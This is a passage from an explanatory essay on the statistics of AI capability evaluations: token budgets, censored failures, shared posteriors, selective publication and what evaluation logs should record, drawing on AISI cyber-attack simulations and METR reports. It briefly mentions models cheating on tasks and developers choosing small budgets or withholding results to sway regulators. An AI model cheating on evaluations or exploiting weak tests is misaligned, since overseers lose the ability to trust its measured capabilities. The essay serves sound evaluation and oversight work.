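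The plan with only short runs gives the most precise estimate at 10 million tokens but no estimate at 100 million. Replacing two of ten long runs with twenty short ones barely changes the error at 100 million and reduces the error at 10 million from 13 points to 8. The best plan in the table starts every run with the small limit and continues some of the failures. It does better than the others because it doesn't use 100 million tokens to find out whether a fresh attempt can get past the first 10 million.

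As in Lotan and colleagues' method, the evaluator has to choose at random which failures to continue, rather than by how promising they look. The evaluator should also give the model the same information about its budget in every run.

AISI and the security company Irregular suggest another way to set a budget, which is to find the limit with the lowest cost per success (the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes). AISI expects this cost to be high at small limits, where few attempts succeed, and to rise again at large ones, where extra tokens mostly prolong hopeless runs. In the example above, a limit of 10 million uses at most 50 million tokens per success, while a limit of 100 million uses at least 106 million. The smaller limit suits a customer who wants cheap successes, but it would hide the 30% of attempts that succeed later. AISI says that finding the cheapest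 point can "maximise capability estimation without overspending", which is true only if nobody needs to know what the model can do with a larger budget.

### Where the comparison with a shop fails

A full observation costs much less in Kumar and Mouchtaki's main example than in an AI test. Raising stock from 80% of maximum demand to the maximum takes only 25% more stock, while raising a token limit from 10 million to 100 million is a tenfold increase. The cost may rise less than tenfold, because many runs end early. In AISI's cyber tests with a limit of 50 million tokens, runs cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost just under $60.

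A newspaper seller can roughly guess the maximum demand and try to stock enough copies to meet it. But a model may never succeed at a task, however much effort it is allowed, so no budget guarantees that we will see how much it needs.

An evaluator's errors are also harder to compare than the seller's. Both of the seller's errors cost money, at a known ratio. An evaluator might cause serious harm by underrating a dangerous model, or waste a customer's money by overrating a useful one, and there is no common measure for the two. The reductions of 23.5% and 61% apply to a seller for whom a missed sale costs four times as much as an unsold unit, and they don't carry over to AI tests.

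Most importantly, a test suite contains tasks of very different lengths, whereas the theory treats each day's demand as a draw from one distribution. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs grows as the time a task takes a skilled person raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1. A 20-hour task would then need 8 to 20 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. A single token limit for the whole suite cuts off the longest tasks first, so limits should rise with task length. An evaluator who can do only a few very long runs should use them mainly on tasks where the model fails at the limit.

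The choice between one long run and several short ones also depends on the task. In the example with success rates of 20% at 10 million tokens and 50% at 100 million, ten independent short attempts have an 89% chance of at least one success, compared with 50% for one long attempt. But if a task always takes more than 10 million tokens, all ten short attempts would fail.

Some tasks don't benefit from larger budgets. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the performance of every model AISI tested levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. A budget can also include limits other than tokens. McFadyen and colleagues varied how many answers a model could submit and whether it could condense its earlier work to make room for more. A report that gives the token limit but not the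 number of submissions leaves out part of the budget.

### Claude Mythos Preview on a 32-step attack

AISI used a mixture of budgets when it tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model made ten attempts at The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, with a limit of 100 million tokens each. It completed all 32 steps in three of the ten attempts, and was the first model to do so. With a flat prior, three successes in ten give a 90% range of 14% to 56% for its success rate at that limit.

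The model averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, three of which it completed. The other seven must have averaged about 18 steps. Progress was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to continue with more. Three completions in ten is therefore a fair estimate of what the model does with that budget, but probably an underestimate of what it could do with a larger one.

Other models had fewer runs at the larger budgets.

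| Models | Runs behind the averages up to 10 million tokens | Runs behind the averages up to 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex | 15 | 5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o | 10 | None |

This resembles the mixed plans above, but the short runs provide almost no evidence about whether a model can complete the whole attack, which took every successful model at least 30 million tokens. They show how far a model gets in the early steps.

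Five long runs are also too few to rule out occasional success. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to complete the attack in all five, but with a flat prior, that leaves a 5% chance that its success rate at 100 million tokens is above 39%. A model as good as Mythos Preview, with a true rate of 30%, would fail five times in a row 17% of the time. It would fail ten times in a row, as Opus 4.6 did, only 3% of the time, so the evidence that Opus 4.6 is weaker than Mythos Preview is much stronger than the evidence that Opus 4.5 is.

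Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. AISI points out that the model got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that come before the equipment. The failure is therefore weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment. An evaluator who wants to know about a late stage of a long task will learn more from a separate test that starts at that stage than from a larger budget for the whole task.

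AISI's paper on the two simulations, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling of the budget added about the same amount of progress, with no plateau in the range tested.

Budgets also affect how fast AI seems to improve, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For the leading models on AISI's shorter cyber tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. An evaluator who kept the old limit to make scores comparable would have underestimated both the current models and the pace of progress. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations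 of models at the same budgets, across a wide range, which keeps the comparison fair.

### Later results, and when to change the task

AISI soon tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If both versions of Mythos Preview had the same limits, their results on The Last Ones give a 90% probability that the newer version has the higher success rate. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

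By December, AISI had moved on to Zero Energy, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model solved it in all 12 runs with its safeguards off. With a flat prior, there is a 95% probability that its success rate in this setting is above 79%.

GPT-6 Astra solved 11 runs, and an infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Leaving that run out puts the lower bound on the model's success rate at 78%. Counting it as a failure would put the bound at 68%, which is too harsh because the problem had nothing to do with the model. If AISI logged when the run stopped, it can record the run as unfinished at that time.

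The two Astra models already solve Zero Energy, so larger budgets would reveal little more about them on that task. To find their limits, AISI needs a harder task, such as a network with people actively defending it. A larger budget might still be informative for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt in AISI's test. If its runs were still making progress when they stopped, AISI should continue a few of them. If they had stalled long before the budget ran out, an easier version of the network would show more about what the model can do.

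## When several parties can share one posterior

Several parties often have to read the same test results. A developer may run the tests, an outside evaluator may check them, and a regulator may then decide whether to allow the model's release. If all three hold the same posterior, they can argue about what to do rather than about what the model can do. They will share a posterior, and it will be calibrated, under five conditions:

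1. They start from the same prior, and it matches the range of models they are likely to meet.
2. They use the same likelihood, and it matches how the testers produced the record.
3. They all see the same attempt log, with the limit and the censoring flag for every attempt.
4. Whoever sets the limits uses only information that everyone can see.
5. Nobody decides which attempts to log or share by looking at how they turned out.

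People can agree on a posterior without it being calibrated. If they apply the same prior and likelihood to the same record, they will reach the same posterior, even if the prior, likelihood and record are all wrong.

| What goes wrong | Do the readers agree? | Are they calibrated? |
|---|---|---|
| They start from different priors | No | At most one of them |
| They use different likelihoods | No | At most one of them |
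| One reader sees extra attempts, which the others lack for reasons unrelated to the results | No | Yes, each on their own information |
| They share a prior that doesn't match the models | Yes | No |
| The log lacks censoring flags, and everyone takes failures for successes | Yes | No |
| The developer bases limits on private results, and the readers overlook this | Yes | No |
| Someone shares only the flattering logs, and the readers overlook this | Yes | No |

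When a developer uses private information to set a time limit, outsiders who don't account for this can badly misjudge the model. In an earlier example, a model needed an average of either 5 or 20 hours, with equal probability, and one failure at 8 hours raised the probability of 20 hours to 77%. Suppose the developer had already tried the model in private, and sets an 8-hour limit for 90% of fast (5-hour) models but only 30% of slow (20-hour) ones. The limit is then evidence that the model is fast, so the correct probability of 20 hours is 53%, but outsiders who ignore how the limit was chosen will still calculate 77%.

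People can also wrongly believe that they share a likelihood. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites two published scores for the language model LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. The scores, 63.7 and 48.8, differed because the testers used different software to run the same questions. Two readers who each trusted one of these scores would disagree about the model without knowing why.

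### Why a correct posterior has no drift

A correct posterior mean equals the prior mean on average. Let θ be the unknown quantity and x the record. Then

Σₓ P(x) · E(θ | x) = Σₓ P(x) Σ_θ θ · P(θ | x) = Σ_θ θ Σₓ P(θ, x) = Σ_θ θ · P(θ) = E(θ).

The second step holds because P(x) · P(θ | x) is the joint probability of θ and x, and summing it over every possible record x gives the prior, P(θ).

If a model's mean effort is equally likely to be 5 or 20 hours, the prior expectation is 12.5 hours. An 8-hour attempt has a 44% chance of failing, which would raise the expectation to 16.5 hours, and a 56% chance of succeeding, which would lower it to 9.4. The average of these two results, weighted by their chances, is 12.5 hours, the same as the prior expectation. For any particular model, though, the estimate tends to move in the right direction. It rises to 14.2 hours on average if the model is slow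 (a mean of 20 hours) and falls to 10.8 if it is fast (a mean of 5).

A developer therefore can't choose tests that will, on average, raise or lower the estimate of a regulator who uses the right prior and likelihood. Regulators can also use this fact to check their own assumptions. If their estimates for many models nearly always rise when the test results arrive, their prior was too low or their likelihood is wrong.

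### Stopping at the first success

An evaluator can keep trying until the model succeeds, and then stop, without doing any harm if they share the whole sequence of attempts. Suppose a model has probability p of succeeding on each attempt, and it fails three times before succeeding. The probability of that sequence is (1 − p)³ · p, whether the evaluator planned to stop at the first success or to make exactly four attempts. The decision to stop depended only on results in the log, so it is ignorable. With a flat prior, evaluators with either plan would expect a success rate of one third.

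The no-drift rule provides a check. With a flat prior, the first success comes on attempt n with probability 1 / (n(n + 1)), and the posterior mean is then 2 / (n + 2). The average posterior mean over all n, weighted by these probabilities, is exactly 1/2, the prior mean.

Classical statisticians have reason to worry about this stopping rule because it can bias the average estimate upward. If the true rate is 10% and each evaluator reports 1/n, where n is the number of attempts up to the first success, the reports average 26%. The average is too high because an evaluator who succeeded on the first attempt counts as much as one who needed thirty. Pooling the attempts removes the problem, since a thousand such evaluators would report a thousand successes in about 10,000 attempts.

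UK AISI's *Early Stopping* describes how Inspect, the institute's software for running evaluations, can automatically skip the remaining repeats of a question once a model has answered it consistently. The log lists everything it skipped. A reader needs that list and the separate results for each task. Suppose a model solves one task 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the evaluator stops each at the first success. The easy task will take 1.1 attempts on average and the hard one 10, so pooling the attempts gives a success rate of 18%, although the average over the two tasks is 50%.

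Sharing only the last attempt would be much worse, because every evaluator would then report one success in one attempt.

### How everyone can agree on 15.4%

Suppose a thousand groups each run ten attempts at tasks that a model solves 10% of the time. Each group publishes all ten of its results if at least one attempt succeeded, and otherwise publishes nothing. The chance of at least one success is

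1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65.1%,

so about 651 groups publish. Their papers contain all 1,000 successes but only 6,510 of the 10,000 attempts. A reader who pools them will estimate a success rate of 15.4%, with a 95% range of 14.5% to 16.2%.

Every reader who does this will get the same answer and become more confident in it as more groups publish. Each paper is an honest and complete record of what its own group did, but the selection happened between groups, so readers can't detect it from any single paper.

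The error is larger when groups are smaller.

| Attempts per group | Share of groups that publish | Pooled success rate (truth: 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 2 | 19% | 53% |
| 5 | 41% | 24% |
| 10 | 65% | 15.4% |
| 50 | 99% | 10.1% |

With ten attempts per group, the pooled rate can't fall below 10% however weak the model is, because every published group has at least one success. A model with a true rate of 1% would appear to have a rate of 10.5%.

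A reader who knows the publication rule can correct for it. The likelihood of a published group with k successes is

C(10, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ / (1 − (1 − p)¹⁰),

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to arrange k successes among ten attempts. The denominator is the probability that the group publishes at all. Applied to the same 651 papers, this likelihood gives 10%, with a 95% range of 9.1% to 10.9%. If all thousand groups had published, the range would have been 9.4% to 10.6%, so the missing groups cost little once the reader allows for them.

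In practice the rule is rarely so strict. If some groups publish their failures, the reader can set those groups aside and apply the corrected likelihood to the rest, as long as groups with one success are as likely to publish as groups with several. But the correction assumes that the model had the same success rate in every group. If a third of the groups had worked on problems the model can never solve, those groups would not have published, and the corrected estimate would still be 10%.

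Published test results have led readers to agree on a doubtful conclusion for other reasons too. According to Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, OpenAI reported that its models o1 and o3 both scored 59% on a version of a practical virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. Any reader would have concluded that o3, the newer model, was no better. The test's designers later ran both models on a harder version, where a model must find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier version may have been close to their ceiling.

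Parties often have no scores to disagree about because only one of them has reported any. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 published results and found this for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. When several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

### What a common prior guarantees

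Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people share a prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's posterior, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

The theorem applies even if neither person reveals any evidence. Suppose a developer says that a model has a 30% chance of passing a test, and an evaluator says 70%. If they share a prior and trust each other's reasoning, each should take the other's figure as a sign of evidence they haven't seen and revise their own. If they still say 30% and 70% after hearing each other's figures, they started from different priors, use different likelihoods, or don't trust each other to update correctly. They can find out which by comparing the probabilities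 each would have given the log before seeing it.

But the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will agree on the right answer, or even on the answer that their combined evidence supports. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin in private and want to know whether the coins match. Each will say 50% whatever their own coin shows, so they agree immediately and learn nothing from each other. If they told each other how the coins landed, they would know the answer. Similarly, evaluators who exchange only their conclusions about an AI model can miss what their combined logs would show.

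### Two firms with one posterior and different interests

Parties who share a posterior may still disagree about how much more they want to learn. Deligiannis and colleagues study this problem with a manufacturer and a retailer. In each period, the manufacturer sets a wholesale price w, and the retailer then decides how many units to order. Each unit costs the manufacturer c to make and sells in the shop for p. Unsold units are worthless. Both firms see the order and the sales but not the unmet demand, so they make the same gamma update and always hold the same posterior. Similarly, Walmart gives its suppliers access to data on store sales and inventory.

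The wholesale price affects how much the firms learn. A retailer who thinks only about the current period orders enough that the probability of selling out is w/p. A lower wholesale price leads to a larger order, which makes both firms more likely to see demand in full.

In one case with exponential demand, the firms trade for 100 periods and start with a vague prior. The shop price is 1, and the manufacturer's best opening price is 0.186, which is below its unit cost of 0.2. By the same formulas, a manufacturer with only one period to trade would charge about 0.45. If the retailer thought only about the current period, the firms would have a 55% chance of seeing demand in full at the higher price and an 81% chance at the lower one. The manufacturer accepts the early loss because it can set better prices later.

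The retailer has more mixed feelings about learning. Better information helps it choose how much to order, but it also removes the manufacturer's reason to keep prices low. For exponential demand, the probability that a forward-looking retailer sells out is

w / (p + V),

where V is the value to the retailer, in the paper's scaled units, of one more period in which both firms see demand in full. If V is positive, the retailer orders more than a short-sighted one would, as a lone seller who learns from sales should. If V is negative, it orders less. With a shop price of 1, a wholesale price of 0.3 and a V of −0.1, for example, the chance of selling out rises from 30% to 33%.

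In the numerical examples, V is positive when the firms expect to trade for a short time and negative when they expect to trade for a long time. V also depends on costs. At a given wholesale price in the first of 100 periods, the retailer orders less than a short-sighted one would when the unit cost is 0.1 or 0.15, about the same at 0.3, and slightly more at 0.5 or 0.7. The manufacturer's price cut more than offsets any reduction, so in all five cases the retailer actually orders more than it would if both firms were short-sighted.

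Deligiannis and colleagues compare the retailer's behaviour to the ratchet effect, in which workers hold back because good results would lead their employer to raise the targets. Those workers usually know something their employer doesn't, whereas the retailer has no private information and slows down learning that would inform both firms equally.

### When a developer sets the budgets

Deligiannis and colleagues don't discuss AI, but a developer that sets its own test budgets might, like the retailer in their model, want to limit what everyone learns. This could happen if larger budgets would reveal more and others would use that knowledge in ways that harm the developer more than the knowledge helps it.

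Tests of dangerous skills can meet this description. A regulator who learns that a model can break into company networks may require expensive safeguards for that model and later ones. In tests of commercial skills, the developer's position is more like the manufacturer's, and it may gladly pay for evaluators' computing so that customers learn what the model can do. So the same company could have reason to allow 100 million tokens on a coding test and 10 million on a hacking test. Fear of liability or of an accident may also give it reason to do the opposite, so the budgets alone would not prove a motive.

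The developer and the regulator can share a posterior even when the test budget is low, as long as the log includes the budget and the developer didn't use private results to choose it. The regulator will know that the test was weak and will update only slightly. But the developer can still influence the regulator's decision by choosing the budget. Kamenica and Gentzkow explained this kind of influence in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), and their argument also applies to test budgets.

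Suppose the parties agree that a model has a 60% chance of being dangerous, and that the regulator will allow its release if the probability is 50% or less. With a large budget, a dangerous model always succeeds at the test and a safe one always fails, so the regulator allows release 40% of the time. Suppose the developer instead chooses a budget so small that a dangerous model fails two times in three. The model then fails with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 80%. After a failure, the probability of danger is 0.4 / 0.8 = 50%, so the regulator allows release 80% of the time.

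The regulator in this example is perfectly calibrated, because half of the released models are dangerous, which matches the posterior. The average posterior is still 60%. The developer has only arranged for the posterior to fall, as often as possible, on the side of the threshold that allows release.

A stricter threshold changes which budget the developer prefers. If the regulator allowed release only when the probability of danger was 10% or less, the developer's best choice would be a budget at which the test misses just 7% of dangerous models. Regulators can also set the budget themselves or leave it to an outside evaluator, which avoids the problem.

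### What to make of a missing result

A developer can also withhold results after seeing them. Economists have studied a similar choice by sellers who know the quality of their goods and can stay silent but can't lie, because buyers could check any claim. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that sceptical buyers can force these sellers to reveal everything.

Suppose each developer has a test score that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and wants readers to think it is high. If readers assumed that unpublished scores averaged 50, every developer with a score above 50 would publish. Unpublished scores would then range from 0 to 50 and average 25, so developers with scores above 25 would publish too. The same reasoning repeats until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

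This depends on readers knowing that the score exists. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that developers can hide bad results if readers think there may be no result to hide. If there is a 75% chance that a developer ran the test, developers who score below 33 will stay silent. Half of the silent developers have no score, and readers would expect them to average 50. The other half are hiding scores that average 17. Readers therefore expect a score of about 33 from a silent developer, so a developer with a lower score gains nothing by publishing it.

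| Chance that the developer ran the test | Scores that the developer withholds |
|---|---|
| 50% | Below 41 |
| 75% | Below 33 |
| 90% | Below 24 |
| 99% | Below 9 |
| 100% | None |

Readers who reason this way remain calibrated on average, but they are unfair to honest developers. They estimate 33 for a developer who never ran the test, when 50 would be right, and the same 33 for one who hides a score of 10. Readers who aren't sceptical are worse off, because they assume 50 and let developers hide every score below that.

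The easiest remedy is to make the test's existence public before anyone knows the result. If a developer announces every planned test, or the law requires certain tests before release, a developer that doesn't report a result can only be hiding something. Bowen and colleagues would require developers by law to report results both with and without safeguards. They note that the second draft of the European Union's code of practice for AI companies called for this comparison, while SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, did not explicitly require it.

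The argument for full disclosure also depends on readers knowing which result the developer would prefer. On a hacking test, a developer may want a low score to reassure regulators or a high score to impress security companies. Readers who don't know which matters more to the developer can't tell whether an unreported score was high or low. Companies may also need to keep the details of dangerous tests secret. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) recommends that such companies show the details to an independent body and publish a statement from it. The public and that body won't share a posterior, but the public will at least know that the results exist.

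### What a shared log should contain

A log that lets several parties reach the same calibrated posterior needs more than a list of scores.

| Field | What readers can't do without it |
|---|---|
| An entry for every attempt, made when it starts | Count the failures, crashes and abandoned runs |
| Task, model version, safeguards, instructions and access route | Tell whether two results concern the same thing |
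| Limits on tokens, time, money and submissions, with any changes | Enter a failure as "more than q" |
| Who set the limits, and what they had already seen | Judge whether the limits are ignorable |
| Effort spent | Update on the attempt |
| Reason for ending: success, wrong answer, limit, refusal, filter, crash or human decision | Choose the right likelihood for the attempt |
| Rule for ending a series of attempts | Check that stopping depended only on logged results |
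| Later changes to scores, with author and reason | See the effect of disqualified runs |
| Rule for publication, announced in advance | Interpret missing results |

Evaluators already have software that can record much of this. The Inspect log format, documented in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, distinguishes completed evaluations from those that were cancelled or ended in an error. If an evaluator changes a setting during a run, such as lifting a time limit, the log stores the new value, the time and the person responsible. It also records who declared a result invalid and when. Giving a reason is optional, but it should be compulsory, because a limit that an evaluator lifts for a promising run isn't ignorable.

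Inspect can automatically rerun evaluations that crashed or whose results someone has declared invalid. An evaluator who shares only the successful reruns leaves out the crashed attempts, which tend to be the long ones. No log format can show that someone has deleted a whole log, so the parties also need to agree in advance on a list of planned evaluations.

Much of the detail is lost before publication. Batzner and colleagues built a shared format and a public database for evaluation results, with tools that convert logs from Inspect and other software. The format has an optional file for individual attempts that can record why each one ended and any error messages. It marks unknown settings as missing rather than filling in a default, and keeps conflicting results side by side. But contributors can add only what the original testers reported. Averaged over the 31 kinds of source in the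 database, only 23% of records state the maximum number of tokens.

Reuel and colleagues found the same problem. Of the results they examined, 96.5% were missing at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the score. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the outside parties gave 16.6% of these settings and the developers gave none.

Reporting standards ask for more, though usually in summary form. STREAM, a standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, asks developers to report the number of runs, the safeguards in place during the test and, where relevant, how many questions the model refused. For full credit, they must also give the maximum time or tokens. These figures would let a reader calculate bounds on a model's success rate, but not update on individual attempts.

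Reed and colleagues compared STREAM with three model reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports were among the most detailed of their time, and all predated the standard. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison. None met the criterion that includes limits on time and tokens. None stated what results would have proved its conclusions wrong, although stating this in advance leaves a developer less room to reinterpret an awkward result.

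NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from a network of government AI institutes, excludes tests of AI agents, tests of refusals and the interpretation of results. This leaves out some of the hardest cases, because agents are the models most likely to run into a limit and refusals are among the hardest missing results to interpret.

METR comes closer than most to sharing a full record. It publishes its analysis code and raw data, so outsiders such as ErnestScribbler could recalculate its time horizons. It normally runs each task six times, up to a limit on tokens and time. Software and human reviewers then look for cheating, and METR checks whether the model had enough tokens. It often has to restart runs because its infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Readers would need to know about those restarts and any limit that METR raised after seeing the results.

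METR also has a rule to publish any estimate "that we can stand behind" once the model is public. This rules out withholding a figure because it is embarrassingly high or low. But METR warns readers not to treat its reporting as "a complete record of the most capable models". It has limited capacity and prioritizes evaluations that inform judgments about the risks of autonomous AI. In May 2026 its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon.

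Gaps caused by limited capacity are harmless if they have nothing to do with how a model performed. The requirement that METR can stand behind its estimate is more of a concern, because an estimate is hardest to defend when a model solves nearly every task or cheats on many of them. The missing models could therefore include some of the strongest, in which case a trend fitted to the published ones would be too low. METR could help readers judge this by listing every model it has started to evaluate, with the date and the reason for any missing estimate.
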